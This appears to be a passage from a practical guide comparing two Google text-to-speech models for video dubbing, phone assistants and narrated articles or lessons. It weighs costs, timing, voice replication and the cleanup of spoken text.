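Dubbing a video into another language requires speech that fits the time available and often sounds like the original speaker. Flash-Lite TTS is a good first choice for dubbing lectures, product videos and other material with one speaker, particularly because Google recommends it for replicated voices.

A company that wants 100 hours of training-video speech in ten languages would need 1,000 hours of audio. At standard prices, that would cost $1,080 with Flash-Lite TTS and $1,620 with Flash TTS. A translator's fee for checking all 1,000 hours would be far larger than the $540 difference.

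The choice of model may depend on the language. The company needs Flash TTS for Swedish, Thai or Swahili, and should consider it for Japanese, where listeners clearly preferred it. Film or television drama is also a reason to switch to Flash TTS, because it requires voice acting.

In dubbing, matching the original timing is harder than choosing the model. A German translation of 75 characters takes about five seconds to say at an ordinary pace. If the English speaker took four, the German voice has to talk 25% faster or the translator has to shorten the line. Developers can ask for rapid or slow speech in the style field, but Google's guide describes no way to set an exact length. The producer may need several attempts, or software that speeds up or slows down the audio.

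Neither model has access to the original performance when it reads a line, so a replicated voice can sound like the speaker but deliver an angry sentence cheerfully. Where the tone matters, a person or another AI model has to listen to the original and write a short direction.

Voice replication may also be unavailable, for example because a former employee won't consent or the company is in a blocked region. A ready-made voice avoids both problems, but the speech no longer sounds like the person on screen.

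### Phone and voice agents

Flash-Lite TTS is the natural choice for a busy telephone service, where callers want quick, accurate answers and the operator wants a predictable bill. It costs a third less per minute than Flash TTS, and a caller asking about a delivery has little need for expressive speech. Its advertised speed still needs testing.

Flash-Lite TTS saves a small business too little to matter. At standard prices, a dental practice whose assistant speaks for 1,000 minutes a month would pay about $27 with Flash TTS and $18 with Flash-Lite TTS. If Flash TTS starts speaking just as quickly in a test and patients like it better, it is worth the extra $9 a month.

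An operator can generate a fixed message such as "Press one for appointments" once and play the same file to every caller. Two hundred messages of nine seconds each are half an hour of audio, which costs 81 cents with Flash TTS and 54 cents with Flash-Lite TTS. At these prices, the operator can use whichever sounds better, though it would be sensible to use the same voice and model for the menu as for the live assistant.

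Language models often format their answers with asterisks, headings and web links, which the speech model may read aloud during a phone call. The developer should tell the language model to write plain spoken sentences, and use a program to remove any formatting that remains, as well as vocal tags that aren't on Google's list.

Numbers need similar care. A date written as "8/10" could mean 8 October or August 10, and a caller can't check the text. The script for Scenario's sample support call spells out an order number as "P P four eight two nine one", so the model is unlikely to misread it. An assistant that reads back bookings or doses should spell out numbers this way, and the developer should test it with the business's real codes.

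### Articles and lessons

Reading articles aloud requires a lot of clear speech, and usually nobody listens to it before publication. Flash-Lite TTS suits this well. Scenario recommends it for online courses and used it for a museum guide and a Brazilian Portuguese news bulletin.

A news site that publishes 100 five-minute articles a day needs about 3,040 hours of speech a year. That costs about $3,300 with Flash-Lite TTS and $4,900 with Flash TTS at the standard prices. The site should save each recording and play it to everyone. Generating a new one for each of 50 listeners per article would cost about $164,000 with Flash-Lite TTS, so reusing recordings saves far more than choosing the cheaper model.

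Flash TTS is a good choice for language lessons, because students copy the pronunciation they hear. Scenario had it read an English story with Spanish phrases mid-sentence, and reports that it switched pronunciation for each phrase and back again, as a Spanish lesson would need. Scenario didn't publish the same test for Flash-Lite TTS, so course makers may want to try both before paying more for Flash TTS.

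Web pages contain a lot of text that makes no sense when read aloud, such as photo credits, "Read more" links and table cells. The publisher's program should take only the article's headline and body, and skip or rewrite any tables and formulas.

Because nobody checks each recording, mistakes are also more likely to reach the public than they are with an audiobook. Staff at a news site can at least listen to a sample every day and keep a list of phonetic respellings for names. A school should first check the lessons that students use every year, because one wrong word in a chemistry instruction could mislead several classes before a teacher notices.
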